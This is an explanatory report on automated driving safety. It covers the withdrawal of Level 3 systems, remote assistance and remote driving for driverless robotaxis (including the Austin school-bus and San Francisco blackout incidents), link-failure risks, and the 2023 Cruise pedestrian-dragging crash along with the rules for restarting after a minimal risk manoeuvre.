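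*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the system must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, and bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds. A safety case could fit the takeover time to the speed, the traffic and the person better than a fixed minimum can. But a fixed minimum is easier for an outsider to check, and it gives a manufacturer less room to argue that its customers need less time.

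Regulation No. 185 is open to objections until the end of January 2027. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation No. 157 if it already has approval under No. 185, which implies that both regulations would remain available. The UN forum is still amending No. 157, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a further supplement for a vote in March 2027.

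### Which Level 3 cars can people buy?

The two German makers that pioneered Level 3 in Europe have withdrawn it from their latest flagship models. Mercedes began offering Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 but left it out of the revised S-Class and EQS, citing weak demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 only from 2024 to mid-2026, as Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready but shelved it before putting it on sale, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技.

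| System | Conditions in which it worked | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | Up to 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic, later up to 95 km/h | Not offered in the revised S-Class and EQS |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Up to 40 mph (64 km/h) in clear daylight, on certain highways in California and Nevada | Not offered in the revised S-Class and EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Up to 60 km/h in slow traffic on approved German motorways, also in the dark | Not offered in the revised 7 Series |
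| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive, Level 3 function | Never reached customers | Shelved |

Jacobs writes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot was the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers. Its withdrawal therefore appears to leave them without one. It is less clear which Level 3 systems private buyers in China and Japan can get. Both countries have their own car makers and approval procedures, and BMW's head of development has pointed to rapid progress in China.

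No system in the table came near the legal maximum of 130 km/h when customers used it. Even at 95 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in ten seconds, about 100 metres less than at 130 km/h. Ordinary drivers have therefore used Level 3 handovers mainly at the speeds where they are easiest, and not very often.

### Should car makers skip Level 3?

Critics of Level 3 object that it relies on a person at the worst possible moment. According to FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, the car must detect a hazard, alert the person and drive safely for several more seconds under uncertain conditions. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, tested a motorway system with its own employees in 2013 and found them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, napping. The company then stopped developing features that needed a person to take over and concentrated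 on cars that could do without one.

The employees had been told to watch the road, though, which a Level 3 fallback user does not have to do. The UN regulation also requires the car to avoid foreseeable collisions itself and to stop if nobody responds. Defenders of Level 3 can therefore argue that an inattentive person usually causes a delay, and that safety does not depend on a quick response. This argument is strongest in a slow traffic jam, where the car can stop in a short distance and the surrounding traffic is also slow. It is weaker at 130 km/h, where stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous, and weaker still if the car has a fault that limits how well it can drive during those ten seconds.

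In a private car, a fallback user is useful even if the car can handle all this and safety does not depend on them. They can drive on through roadworks that would leave a Level 4 car waiting at the roadside. Critics can respond that such a car hardly needs a fallback user, so its maker might as well build a Level 4 car, but Level 4 is much further off for private buyers. Mercedes expects to put it into its production passenger cars only after 2030.

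For now, makers are moving down to Level 2 rather than up to Level 4. FleetPoint argues that this avoids the handover problem because the driver stays engaged. Level 2 does avoid the formal handover procedure, but drivers then have to notice problems themselves, possibly without any warning and certainly without a guaranteed ten seconds to take over. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant lets people take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. A driver who is watching the road can take over more easily than one absorbed in a film. The operator in Tempe was also supposed to watch the road, and a later section considers how long people can stay attentive.

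A fair comparison would need crash rates for Level 2 and Level 3 cars on the same roads at the same speeds, but Level 3 cars have been too rare and too slow to provide much useful data. The makers' decisions don't show which level is safer either, because their stated reasons are mostly commercial. BMW's system cost roughly €6,000 (about 146,000 Czech crowns) and worked only in slow motorway traffic in one country. Mercedes charged American customers $2,500 a year on top of the price of the hardware.

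Part of that cost pays for a safe handover. Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes, power supply and some duplicate sensors, so that a single fault does not leave the car out of control before the person is ready to take over. A maker could save money by leaving these out, but it would lose its best reply to the critics. It could instead give buyers more for their money by making the system useful more often. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, without a firm date, and BMW says it is also continuing to develop Level 3.

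## How do people help a vehicle that has no driver?

When the automated driving system (ADS) in a Level 4 vehicle can't resolve a situation, there is no driver to take over, so a person elsewhere has to help over a radio link, usually by answering a question while the ADS stays in control. This arrangement fails if the answer is wrong, if nobody is free to give one, or if the link drops. In Austin, a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus after receiving a wrong answer. In San Francisco, many Waymo cars stood in the road during a power cut because the answers came too late.

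### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote monitoring gives the operator the least influence over the vehicle. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes an operator who watches the vehicle's behaviour and technical condition in real time and can send only general commands. Remote assistance and remote driving give the operator more influence, but a lost connection then matters more.

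| Kind of support | What the person can command | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | General commands, but none of the driving | The vehicle drives on unobserved |
| Remote assistance | Answers, approvals and suggested paths, which the ADS carries out | The vehicle drives on if it can manage without help, and otherwise waits or pulls over |
| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration | Nobody is driving, so the vehicle must stop by itself |

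An assistant can correct what the ADS has perceived, for example by telling it that the object ahead is only a plastic bag. Assistants can also work out a path with the system or specify an exact trajectory for it to follow. In some remote driving systems, an emergency function in the vehicle overrides the remote driver if their steering or braking would cause a collision.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay in the connection can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

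Hans and Walter nevertheless consider remote driving the better support at roadworks and other places where the road has changed. A remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving and continue for miles without lane markings. They argue that an assistant can help only when the vehicle is stationary, so it must first complete a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and may hold up traffic. They accept that assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay. Hans works for Vay, which develops and operates remotely driven vehicles. The claim that the vehicle must first stop also seems too strong for Waymo's cars, which can request help while still able to proceed.

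American operators of driverless vehicles mostly avoid remote driving. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its remote staff can give only information and advice. Markey's office published this reply with letters from other companies.

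| Company | What remote staff may do | What the vehicle does without help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | Looks for a place to pull over if the connection fails |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, shift the car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Tesla's letter does not describe this |

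Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car only after everything else has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The car must be stationary when they take over, and the system checks the connection before it accepts a command. The connection can still fail during the move, but a car moving at 10 mph needs little room to stop.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained staff member can move it forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

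### One request from start to finish

The ADS requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle that it may or may not be allowed to drive around. Waymo's software passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and replies, on average within seconds. The ADS then decides whether to use the reply, and the assistant returns to a general pool to wait for a request from any other car.

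Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the automated driving system (ADS) resolves the situation before anyone responds to its request for help, perhaps because the obstacle has moved or the car has come close enough for its sensors to get a clearer view.

The ADS has to check an assistant's answer because the street may have changed since the assistant looked. In a video Waymo published in 2024, an assistant suggests a route, but the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the same space. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The assistant then proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does.

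The scene around the vehicle changes far more while a remote assistant thinks than during the delay in the communication link. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h moves 25 metres if the assistant takes five seconds to answer, but only about 1 metre during a link delay of 250 milliseconds.

For the same reason, collision avoidance can't depend on an assistant. In a Santa Monica collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

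### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended, so state law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

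Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No crash occurred.

The car in Austin had stopped correctly, and the human assistant put the children at risk by releasing it. The ADS was poorly placed to catch this mistake. It can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject the path if a cyclist is in the way. But here the assistant supplied the one fact that the ADS could not determine with confidence. If the ADS had been able to verify the answer, it would probably not have needed to request it.

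The ADS could still treat an answer as evidence instead of taking it as settled. Suppose it was 80 per cent sure that it faced a school bus with active signals, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 1 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to

0.8 × 0.01/(0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99)

or about 4 per cent. That is still above the 1 per cent threshold in the earlier braking example, so the car should stay where it is. A "No" from another assistant would reduce the probability to about 0.04 per cent, provided that the two people's mistakes are independent. They might not be if both look at the same unclear picture. Waiting also costs little here, because a school bus soon moves on.

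Markey's office reasonably concludes that the case casts doubt on assurances from all seven companies that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow link had delivered outdated information. These explanations seem less likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the assistant saw. As of March 2026, investigators had not determined the cause.

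Waymo had blamed earlier incidents of this kind on its software, which could let a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. On 17 November 2025 the company installed an update that it believed made its cars better than human drivers in this situation (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 10 December, about a month before the assistant's error, it told the US road safety regulator of a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Better software could have prevented that error only if the car had not needed to ask for help or had given less weight to the answer.

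One case can't show how often assistants are wrong. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many answers they give, and Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene.

### Who answers Waymo's cars

In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but assistants do not continuously watch particular cars. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week.

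The assistants work at four sites, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. About half are in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. If one site fails, the system reassigns its work to another.

| Connection | Stated one-way delay |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and US sites | About 150 ms (median) |
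| Vehicle and sites abroad | About 250 ms (median) |
| Alert about a possible collision | About 100 ms (design value) |

Waymo argues that physical distance matters less than the route that data takes through the network, and notes that its two American sites are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. Both are right, but the extra 100 milliseconds is small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to answer. Half of all transmissions also take longer than these medians, and an unusually slow connection could matter more than a typical one. For May Mobility, another operator of driverless vehicles, Markey's office gives a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500.

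Assistants have to pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. Waymo measures their accuracy and speed, and immediately suspends the certificate of anyone who makes a mistake until they have had more training. This may keep standards high, but it also gives assistants a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, and its auditors spent several days at one of the sites. They examined training, safety processes and whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo says its practices passed. The answer in Austin came some time after the audit, and an audit of procedures can't rule out individual errors.

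### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, they also send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and those waiting for an answer added to the congestion. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo said that its cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. It counted 829 vehicles that had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

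Waymo was slow to publish the scale of the problem. At a conference held by state regulators in January, its representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March, city officials used Waymo's data to report nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). If the counts of stops and cars cover the same vehicles and hours, each car averaged about two of these stops.

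The surge also made it harder to report a stranded car. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City dispatchers called the line 31 times in all, an official says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In a summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo attributes both the late answers and the delays on the hotline to the surge in requests. The city therefore couldn't rely on the hotline as an independent backup. (A later section covers the police and fire crews who have to move stuck vehicles.)

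Answering robotaxis' requests for help in the order they arrive may not clear a street. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line sent its request last, the cars behind it can't move even after an assistant approves their requests. A person or the software has to work out which car to free first.

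### How a backlog grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly a staff of this size can fall behind. If *N* vehicles each send *r* requests an hour and each request occupies an assistant for *s* seconds, the average number of assistants needed is

*A* = *Nrs*/3,600

The table assumes 3,000 vehicles, 70 assistants and 30 seconds per request. The 30 seconds is illustrative, since Waymo says only that answers take "a matter of seconds".

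| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per minute | Assistants needed | Growth of the backlog at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | None |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | None |
| 2.8 | 140 | 70 | None, but no spare capacity |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 60 a minute |
| 8 | 400 | 200 | 260 a minute |

If each vehicle makes one request per hour, almost two-thirds of the 70 assistants are free. If each makes four, 200 requests arrive per minute and the assistants can answer only 140. After ten minutes, the backlog is nearly 600 requests, and a car that joins the queue waits about four minutes.

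The backlog eventually levels off because a stopped car meets no new junctions and so sends no new requests. This happens when 2,100 cars are still moving, since they send the 140 requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 900 are standing in the street, for an average of more than six minutes per stop.

A shared pool of assistants is efficient on an ordinary day. Even if 63 of the 70 were busy on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of little more than a second, provided requests arrive independently. During a blackout, requests are not independent because hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, so a staffing level based on normal days is a poor guide to how the service will cope.

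The published figures do not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for 70 assistants, and the crossings were presumably spread over a much longer period. Answers may have taken far longer than usual because the streets were chaotic, or cars may have sent repeated requests about the traffic around them. Perhaps only some assistants were certified for this type of question, or fewer were on duty in December than in February. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered without knowing the number of requests and how long each took.

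Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to human assistants. It is giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and says it is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Fewer requests make a backlog less likely but also remove a human check, so the change is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but assistants approved an unknown share of them.

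A company can also limit how many cars depend on its assistants. Zoox says it monitors their workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. If it had done this as soon as the queue began to grow, fewer cars would have been left waiting at junctions.

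What a vehicle does when no answer comes is just as important. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if an assistant fails to respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars pull over if the connection fails, but in San Francisco the connection could be working while nobody was free to answer, and the cars waited. A deadline like the 30 seconds in the French shuttle proposal would cover both a failed connection and a lack of free staff. On a crowded city street, though, a car may have nowhere to pull over once the deadline has passed.

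Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. (A later section deals with the legal duties of remote staff.)

### If the link fails where the automation can't drive

A lost connection is most dangerous where a vehicle most needs help. If the link fails while a remote operator is guiding a car through a construction site, the operator loses control of the car. The ADS may be unable to stop it safely because the site is outside its operational design domain (ODD). The car could hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

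Brettin and colleagues propose that teleoperation, meaning either remote assistance or remote driving, should be possible only in conditions where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) without any connection. A dedicated on-board system would carry out the manoeuvre. These conditions would form a separate operational design domain (ODD) for teleoperation.

In one example, the ADS can drive on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather but not in rain. In rain, a remote operator can drive the car, and the dedicated system can stop it. Neither the ADS nor the teleoperation system can handle snow.

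| Weather | Who may drive | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | The ADS or a remote operator | The car can continue or stop by itself |
| Rain | A remote operator | The dedicated system performs an MRM |
| Snow | Neither | The question should not arise, because the car should already have stopped |

The authorities might then allow the car on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

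Most existing approaches focus on the network instead. A company may allow remote driving only on roads where it has measured a good connection, or make the vehicle slow down where the connection is poor. But the company does not control the phone masts or how many people are using them, so it can hardly guarantee that the link will hold. Another approach keeps a corridor in front of the vehicle free of obstacles, so the vehicle can brake in a straight line if the link fails. At 30 km/h, a car that begins to brake at 4 m/s² half a second after losing the link needs about 13 metres to stop. The clear corridor protects whatever is ahead, but the vehicle behind may still run into the car. In earlier simulations, Brettin and other researchers found a high probability of such a collision in a common urban situation, even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

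The proposal changes what a company has to prove. Let *f* be the number of times the link fails per hour of remote driving, and *q* the probability that a failure then causes harm. The expected number of harmful events per hour is

*h* = *fq*

Suppose that a regulator accepts one harmful event in 10 million hours. If one link failure in ten causes harm, the link may fail only once in a million hours, or about once every 114 years of continuous driving. No mobile network can promise that. If an MRM prevents harm in all but one of 100,000 failures, the link may fail once every 100 hours. (The figures are illustrative, and do not come from the paper or a safety standard.)

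A poor connection would still make the car stop more often, which would be annoying and might be unsafe if stops became very frequent. But the manufacturer would mainly have to prove the safety of equipment it can design and test, rather than that of a network that others run. Brettin and colleagues suggest that ordinary quality management could then be enough for the connection, without a strict automotive safety rating.

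That equipment would be difficult to build because it has to perceive its surroundings and choose a safe place to stop in the same conditions that the ADS couldn't handle. The researchers accept that this amounts to a Level 4 system, even though companies often hope that remote operators will spare them some of the difficulties of Level 4. The need for such equipment also means that teleoperation can't extend a car's ODD to everywhere a person could drive. The researchers allow that leaving the teleoperation ODD might be justified in an emergency, such as a rescue during a natural disaster, when staying put could be more dangerous.

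Whether the proposal is practical depends on how much easier it is to stop safely at a construction site than to drive through it. A car that only has to stop needs to understand only the next few dozen metres. But if workers and traffic surround it, finding a safe place to stop may require nearly all the abilities that the ADS lacked. The paper illustrates the idea with an example and doesn't test a working system. Ole Hans of Vay is one of its four authors and also one of the two people who favour remote driving at roadworks.

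## When is a stopped vehicle still in danger, and how does it leave the stop?

Signalling keeps other trains away from a stopped train, but nothing comparable protects a stopped car. Other vehicles may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. Moving it again can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over by itself with her trapped underneath.

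### Where the vehicle stops

The danger of being hit from behind depends mainly on the speed of the other traffic. The table shows how far away an approaching driver must notice a stopped car to stop in time, assuming the driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Road | Speed of approaching car | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 130 km/h | 181 m |
| Rural road | 100 km/h | 120 m |
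| City street | 50 km/h | 44 m |

On a motorway, a truck may hide the stopped car until the truck changes lanes, so the driver behind the truck first sees the car from far less than 181 metres away. A collision there is also likely to be worse, because a car at 130 km/h has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

Kröger and Brettin consider a motorway lane the most dangerous place to stop, and say an operator should urgently try to move the car back into traffic or onto the shoulder. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, but a car leaving it has to join fast traffic from a standstill. In a city, traffic is slower and drivers are used to stopped cars, so the operator has more time, but a car in a traffic lane should still move aside if it can do so safely.

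This ranking is illustrative and not based on crash data. Kröger and Brettin also treat urban and rural roads together for simplicity, which seems too favourable to rural roads, where traffic can be almost as fast as on a motorway and there is often no shoulder.

### Braking when the connection fails

A remotely driven car that loses its connection may brake in a straight line. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated how this would affect the car behind.

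They took about 186,000 starting scenes, each with one vehicle following another, from drone recordings of a straight city road with a 50 km/h speed limit. In each scene, they assumed the vehicle in front was remotely driven and had just lost its connection. It then braked at either 3.41 m/s², which they chose as a compromise between a person's normal and emergency braking, or half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and braked at up to 3.41 m/s².

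The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision, using the simpler of their two models of the driver behind.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

The other model, in which the driver brakes more gradually, mostly gave higher figures, up to 86 per cent. However, it was designed to study traffic flow rather than rear-end collisions.

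If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least as long as the distance the rear car covers before its driver brakes. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 2 seconds, that is 28 metres. If the front car brakes only half as hard as the rear car, a gap of about 7 metres is enough. But the front car's stopping distance then doubles, from 28 to 57 metres, and unless it can steer itself, it may leave its lane or hit something ahead.

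The percentages are not crash rates, because successive video frames of the same two cars count as separate scenes and the simulation does not include how often connections fail. The longest reaction times are cautious values meant to cover slow drivers as well. The simulation also leaves out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, which could prevent many of these collisions.

The driver behind has no visible reason to expect the car ahead to brake. Even with a reaction time of 1 second, 8 per cent of the scenes ended in a collision. Designers therefore can't assume that immediate braking is safe, even at city speeds. Germany's 2025 rules for remotely driven vehicles require a system for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) that is separate from automatic emergency braking. According to Brettin and colleagues, the rules do not specify what that system must be able to do.

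### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against a red pedestrian signal. She crossed the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi but stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The driver of a Nissan hit her there, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash in a technical report, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with the California Public Utilities Commission.

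| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph (35 km/h). |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of the point of impact. |
| −0.25 s | The automated driving system (ADS) begins to command braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
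| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again in order to pull over. |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |

The woman survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi should have made an emergency stop after this collision, but the ADS classified it as a side impact, for which Cruise had programmed it to pull over to the outermost lane. The ADS located the impact using its tracking data from just before the collision. At that moment, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the ADS placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

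A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the ADS rejected the stopping place. If the map had been correct, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, despite misclassifying the collision.

The ADS never recognised that it was dragging somebody. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the ADS detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. It stopped the car only because the wheel data suggested a fault. Otherwise, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

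Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the initial collision, and that the robotaxi might not have either. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Exponent's own calculations show that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. That would have required an instant response when she landed in its lane, but the Nissan had hit her about 2 seconds earlier, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent also states that responding to this earlier collision might not have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 0.78 seconds.

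According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November 2023 because its software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed stopped. The affected software was running on 950 vehicles.

### Why the pull-over should have waited

The robotaxi braked and pulled over automatically, but the earlier argument for acting before a person decides justifies only the braking, because once the car had stopped, there was time to find out what had happened. Moving could make the injuries much worse, while waiting on a street with a 25 mph speed limit would usually have done little harm.

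Remote staff had no chance to intervene because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. According to Koopman's timeline, they connected to its video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One staff member later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had stayed stopped, perhaps for only a few seconds, a person could have supplied the information that the ADS lacked.

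Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. A follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also suggests waiting for remote confirmation after any crash with a pedestrian.

The rule used earlier for needless stops also applies here. If moving with somebody under the car is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary wait, the car should stay where it is unless the probability that somebody is there is below 1 per cent. An ADS that has just hit something and lost track of it has little evidence that the probability is that low. Cruise's design distinguished collisions after which the car should stay from those after which it should pull over, but it let the ADS act on its classification immediately, when that classification was least reliable.

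A car should not always wait, though. After a minor collision in a motorway lane, following traffic may be more dangerous than a short move to the shoulder. A car standing on a railway crossing may have to leave immediately. Designers could allow exceptions for such places, since recognising a motorway should be much easier than recognising a person under the car. But the ADS would have to know reliably where the car is standing, which the Cruise map got wrong.

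### Why vehicles stop and what the operator can do

Kröger and Brettin list almost 30 reasons for an MRM, because the cause of a stop affects how a vehicle can leave it. They divide the reasons into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Difficulty in leaving the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failure within the operational design domain (ODD) | Crash, sensor fault, software error, power failure, lost radio connection, sudden ice | The vehicle may no longer steer, brake or perceive its surroundings reliably |
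| Reaching or exceeding the limits of the ODD | Incorrect road markings, no reliable sensor information, nobody takes over at the boundary | The vehicle may work perfectly but be unable to drive in these conditions |
| Unexpected or not considered in the design | Passengers behaving incorrectly, temporary instructions from outside, a rare combination of events | There may be no prepared procedure |

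The difficulties in the last column are partly inferences from the examples. The boundaries between the groups are not always clear. For example, local heavy rain and fog are in the first group, but they could also take a car outside its ODD.

The operator can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic or let it "limp" to a better place with reduced performance. A car that stopped on a motorway's hard shoulder because of heavy rain may be able to continue once the rain ends. But the operator could still decide that joining fast traffic from a standstill is more dangerous than staying.

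If a component fails and the car stops in a motorway lane, the operator should check whether it can still drive to the shoulder. Attempting this may make matters worse, because the operator's connection could drop halfway or the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may also have adjusted to a stationary car and not expect it to move.

The best choice depends partly on how soon help can arrive. Suppose that each minute in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and each minute on the shoulder is a tenth as dangerous. Limping to the shoulder carries a further risk of 0.1 per cent. (These figures are illustrative.)

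| Wait for a recovery truck | Risk of staying in the lane | Risk of moving and then waiting on the shoulder | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.10% | 0.11% | Stay |
| 45 minutes | 0.45% | 0.145% | Move |

An operator therefore needs to know where the recovery truck is as well as what has gone wrong with the car.

For five of the reasons, Kröger and Brettin drew up "scenario trees" in two sessions with up to eight specialists. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches through yes-or-no questions to different outcomes. In most cases, the car could begin an MRM safely and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). In some, it would keep driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits.

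Many of the scenarios ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. This gives the operator much responsibility, especially as most of the information comes from the stranded car. If a camera failure caused the stop, the operator may be unable to see whether the lane beside the car is clear. A stop can also become more dangerous while the operator decides, for example if a traffic jam clears and other vehicles speed up.

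The branches of the trees have no probabilities, so the trees show what could happen but not how often. They are most useful for finding situations that a manufacturer has not prepared the operator for.

### What the rules require before a vehicle moves again

The table sets the EU and ISO requirements mentioned earlier beside the more specific German and Swiss rules, following Kröger and Brettin's account.

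| Rules | Requirement |
|---|---|
| European Union | The ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both must confirm that the cause of the MRC is gone. The operator may be in the vehicle or remote. |
| ISO 23793-1:2024 | A person must always interact with the system before operation resumes. |
| Germany | The operator checks the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and accepts or selects one. If the car asks for an alternative, the operator must suggest one. |
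| Switzerland | If the ADS cannot leave the MRC, only a driver present at the vehicle may move it. |

If a manufacturer's safety concept includes remote operators, the EU rules require cameras or similar equipment to show them the vehicle's interior and surroundings. But the rules leave the procedure after an MRM to the manufacturer's operating manual. They give no instructions for a car whose fault persists, or one that can still drive but has lost a backup, such as its reserve power supply.

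Read literally, the EU condition would keep a car with a permanent fault in a motorway lane, even if driving slowly to the shoulder were safer. The condition also concerns only the cause of the stop, so a car could pass its self-check because a sensor is working again, even when there is no safe gap in the traffic. On a driverless railway, by contrast, a released train still needs separate permission from the signalling system to move.

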